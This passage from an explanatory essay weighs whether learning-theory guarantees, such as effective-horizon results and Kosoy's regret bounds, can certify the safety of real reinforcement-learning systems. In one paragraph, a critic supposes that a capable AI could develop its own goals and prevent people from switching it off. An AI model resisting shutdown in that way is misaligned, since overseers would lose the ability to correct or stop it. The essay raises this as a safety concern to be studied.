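Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the effective horizon requires the environment's full table. Anyone who has that table can compute the best policy without learning, so the measure is useful for explaining results but not for certifying a new system. The effective horizon also does not account for generalisation between similar states. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, an agent can succeed by memorising a single sequence of actions, which would not work in a warehouse where people move about.

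### Stochastic environments

In a follow-up study, Laidlaw and colleagues made the 155 environments random by adding a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. A memorised sequence of actions then usually fails, and GORP solved only 26 environments. To replace it, they designed SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning). Like GORP, SQIRL explores at random, but it trains a neural network to estimate the random policy's values, so that experience in one state can help in others. It then improves these estimates by looking a few steps ahead.

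SQIRL solved 69 environments, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. Its step counts correlated at 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO's and DQN's was only 0.48. In six full-length Atari games, it beat both in three and lost to both in two.

The close match supports the idea that deep reinforcement learning succeeds where a little planning on top of random behaviour is enough. But the comparison somewhat favours SQIRL, because the researchers searched for its best settings in each environment and tuned PPO and DQN only slightly.

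The study compares the algorithms' results and not the numerical bound. For neural networks, the bound on SQIRL's steps is roughly

k · 5^k · H³ · d · A^h / ε,

where h is a stochastic version of the effective horizon and d is the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to functions with numerical outputs. Suppose k = 1, H = 50, A^h = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and the network has a pseudo-dimension of a million. The bound is then about 10¹⁷ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The experiments used five million. A theory can therefore identify what makes an environment easy and still give a bound that is useless as a certificate.

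The proof also assumes that the network generalises well to new cases from the distribution it trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues base this assumption on experience with neural networks. The non-vacuous bounds computed for language models so far apply to heavily compressed models.

More recently, *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (2025) used a benchmark called Pharos to examine the limits of measures calculated from tables. One limit follows from the definition of a table. If one robot receives the exact coordinates of every box and another has to work them out from camera images, their environments can have identical tables. Every measure calculated from the table is then the same for both, but the second robot probably has a much harder learning problem.

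### From a small proof to a large system

To infer that a large system is safe from a theorem about small environments, a developer needs four premises: the system uses the analysed algorithm, the algorithm's structural assumptions still hold at scale, the hidden constants are small enough, and the proved property is the one that safety requires.

The theorem in BRIDGE covers GORP, which differs from the algorithms in use. Laidlaw and colleagues partly closed this gap by proving bounds for two variants of GORP that more closely resemble PPO and DQN. The gap is wider for language models. If each token is an action, there may be 100,000 actions at every step. GORP would then need at least 100 billion tokens to find a 1,000-token answer to a single prompt, even with k = 1 and m = 1, so exhaustive search over the next token can't explain why reinforcement learning works for language models.

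Theorems also leave out many details of training in practice. AISI asks for a systematic catalogue of these details, including momentum, batch sizes, learning-rate schedules and normalisation. For each, it wants either a good theoretical understanding or reasonable assurance that the omission does not matter.

The structural assumption raises the same difficulty as choosing a certification distribution. Acting on the random policy's values was optimal in 67% of the BRIDGE environments. If these were independent draws from the environments a developer cares about, Hoeffding's inequality would give 95% confidence that the property holds in at least 57% of the developer's environments. But the BRIDGE environments come from benchmarks, which researchers probably choose partly because algorithms can make progress on them, and they had to be small enough to tabulate. The 57% bound therefore doesn't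 apply to an environment such as a warehouse, which was not drawn from that collection.

How much the constants matter depends on the purpose. A formula that always overestimates regret by a factor of 31 still ranks environments correctly. In a certificate, the same factor turns a regret of 1% into 31%, and a system that would be usable at 1% may be useless at 31%. Since average regret shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, bringing the bound back down to 1% takes nearly 1,000 times as many steps.

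The experiments also measured how soon an algorithm finds an optimal policy, not how much harm it does before then. An agent that crashes in every episode for four million steps and then plays perfectly counts as a success. This measure is reasonable for a game that restarts after each attempt, but not for a robot that can injure people while it learns.

### Why impossibility results carry over more easily

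A guarantee for a class of environments has to hold in every environment in the class, so adding environments can make it false. An impossibility result only requires that every learner fails in at least one environment in the class, so it stays true when the class grows. For example, if a class of realistic warehouses includes both arrangements of the two identical doors, and the robot cannot tell them apart, no learner can have low regret in all of those warehouses.

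A developer can get around such a result by narrowing the guarantee, for example to cover only warehouses with labelled doors or a mentor.

An impossibility proof does not show that a particular system will fail. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for deterministic environments, every algorithm needs about HA^H/2 steps in some environment, yet PPO solved 95 of the 155 environments they tested within five million steps.

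Results about computation have the same limitation. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that when traps are possible, even approximating the best policy for a given prior is NP-hard, and that this holds with only a small number of deterministic hypotheses. This means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But NP-hardness concerns the worst problems in the class, and a typical warehouse may be much easier.

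In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy described a similar puzzle about deep learning. Theorems show that training on arbitrary data can be infeasible even when a neural network could represent the correct answer perfectly. Yet networks learn from text, sound and images. Kosoy concluded that the world must have some general property that makes it learnable, perhaps that it consists of parts one can understand separately. But he said that nobody has a full mathematical description of this property.

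### Whether learning theory will reach the systems in use

Kosoy argues that safety research needs a theory because measurements alone do not extrapolate reliably. A trend can hold for years and then change abruptly, or developers can switch to an algorithm that behaves differently. A theory could explain when to expect such changes, even if it produced no exact numbers. Kosoy compares a safety proof to a proof in cryptography, which reduces the question of whether a system is safe to whether the proof's assumptions hold. The system can still be unsafe if they don't, just as a secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

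Kosoy told Petillo about three ways the theory could become useful. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with the theory of agents. They might design new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might reason by analogy, as the designers of deep Q-learning did when they adapted a simpler algorithm that already had a theory.

Kosoy also claims, more strongly, that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. On this view, deep reinforcement learning already satisfies such a bound, and the task is to find the prior and the rate.

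The claim is trivial if any prior counts as "natural". For example, a robot that always opens the left door has zero regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the warehouse being on the left. To be useful for safety, the prior has to give non-negligible weight to the environments the system will meet. The rate at which regret falls matters just as much, since regret can stay large for 10¹⁵ steps and still vanish in the limit.

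The priors that researchers can already handle efficiently are too limited to describe the real world in detail. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists priors over environments with few states and over environments with linear or similar structure. These priors also exclude traps and usually do not favour simple explanations. Kosoy hopes for a "frugal universal prior" that covers a wide variety of environments but still allows efficient learning.

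In an online discussion of Kosoy's work, a critic doubted that algorithms resembling Bayesian updating would ever become capable enough. The critic argued that a system may need to choose what to think about and learn which thoughts are useful in order to invent new concepts. Such a system could develop its own goals, and might prevent people from switching it off because that would interfere with those goals. The critic was therefore suspicious of proofs that never discuss these dangers.

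Kosoy's approach partly answers this. If resisting shutdown counts as a serious loss, a sufficiently low regret bound rules it out, whatever goals the system has. The critic replies that the difficulty then lies in proving the bound. If some capable algorithms develop harmful goals, no proof can cover all capable algorithms. A proof must use some feature that distinguishes the safe ones, and so must address the danger directly. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether researchers can prove useful bounds for powerful algorithms without first understanding how those algorithms form goals.

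The experiments with the effective horizon give each side some support. Researchers did use theory to identify a property that helps explain when widely used algorithms work, as Kosoy would hope. But they found it by studying environments they had already tabulated, and the property gives no information about an agent's goals.

Another response is to rely on methods that work well even if nobody can prove a useful bound. In an online exchange about Christiano's research agenda, a defender argued that developers may not need a proof because they can check by experiment whether training is succeeding. A critic asked what would happen if an algorithm with only an exponential bound were later applied to a much harder problem, and suggested that developers might detect this during use and then train more or switch methods.

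Developers could do without a bound when the failure is slow learning. If PPO has not solved a game after five million steps, they can see that and stop, though they lose time and money. Waiting to see failure does not work if the first sign of a harder problem is an accident that nobody can reverse. Without a bound, developers have no advance warning, and how much that matters depends on whether they can recover from the first failure and learn from it.

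AISI wants theory that applies to real systems instead of idealised substitutes such as Solomonoff inductors, which consider every computer program as a possible explanation and cannot be computed. In particular, it wants planning and calculating Bayesian regret to take time polynomial in the length of the environment's description. It mentions two of Kosoy's proposals as possible starting points.

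Even polynomial time may be too slow. If the time grows with the cube of the length of the environment's description, a 100-bit description takes about a million operations. A description as long as the weights of an 8-billion-parameter network, 128 billion bits, would take about 2 × 10³³. For a guarantee to be usable on the largest current hardware, it therefore needs either a very efficient algorithm or a much shorter description.
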